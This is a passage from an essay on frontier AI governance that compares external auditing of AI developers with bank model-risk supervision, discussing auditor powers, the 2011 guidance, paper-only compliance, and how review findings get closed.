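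Examination by a supervisor is therefore the safeguard that AI developers need most, and they can't adopt it by themselves. They can invite embedded assessors, but those assessors would have no power to compel evidence or order changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something closer to a bank examination. Outside auditors would get deep, secure access to non-public information and would examine internal deployment and safety decisions as well as released products. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, the first of which is a baseline for frontier AI. Auditors could establish much of what a supervisor would want to know, but a government would still have to give someone the power to act on it.

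Bank supervisors don't offer a tested method for frontier AI. Two months before they replaced the 2011 guidance, Sharma argued for refining it to cover AI agents while keeping independent validation and effective challenge. The agencies instead left generative and agentic AI out of the new version, so an AI developer that adopts bank practice now would be trying it on models that bank supervisors were not ready to cover.

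A later version of the guidance could help AI reviewers indirectly. Under the 2011 text, banks were to ask outside model suppliers for test results and a clear account of each model's limitations. If supervisors applied such a rule to generative AI, banks might refuse to buy a model without that evidence. A reviewer who wanted two more weeks of tests could then argue that large customers would ask for the results.

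### When validation becomes paperwork

A company can adopt all these safeguards and change very little. The main rival hypothesis Ellul and Yerramilli considered was that banks appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors and leave the real power with traders and executives. Their results count against this being generally true of the banks they studied, but JPMorgan's 2012 review came close to fitting the hypothesis. The reviewers wrote an action plan and the paperwork was in order, but staff kept copying numbers between spreadsheets.

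Schuett fears the same at AI developers. A pause is so expensive that staff may tick the boxes in a safety framework without asking whether the safeguards work. He also mentions an old worry that companies may care more about being seen to be audited than about what the auditor finds.

More documents would make this worse if reviewers wrote them instead of testing models. Recording how each finding was resolved would be more useful. Suppose reviewers raise 40 findings in a year, and the company closes 36 by adding an explanation and 4 by changing a model or safeguard. The 36 closures may be proper, since many of METR's objections to Anthropic's reports concerned missing explanations. But an auditor should reopen a sample of them to check whether the danger remains despite the explanation.

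The person who raised a finding should also be the one who closes it. Under that rule, JPMorgan's reviewers would have had to see the automated calculation working before they could close the finding. A product manager in a hurry may press a reviewer to close a finding early, so the auditor would need to see the evidence as well as the reviewer's signature.
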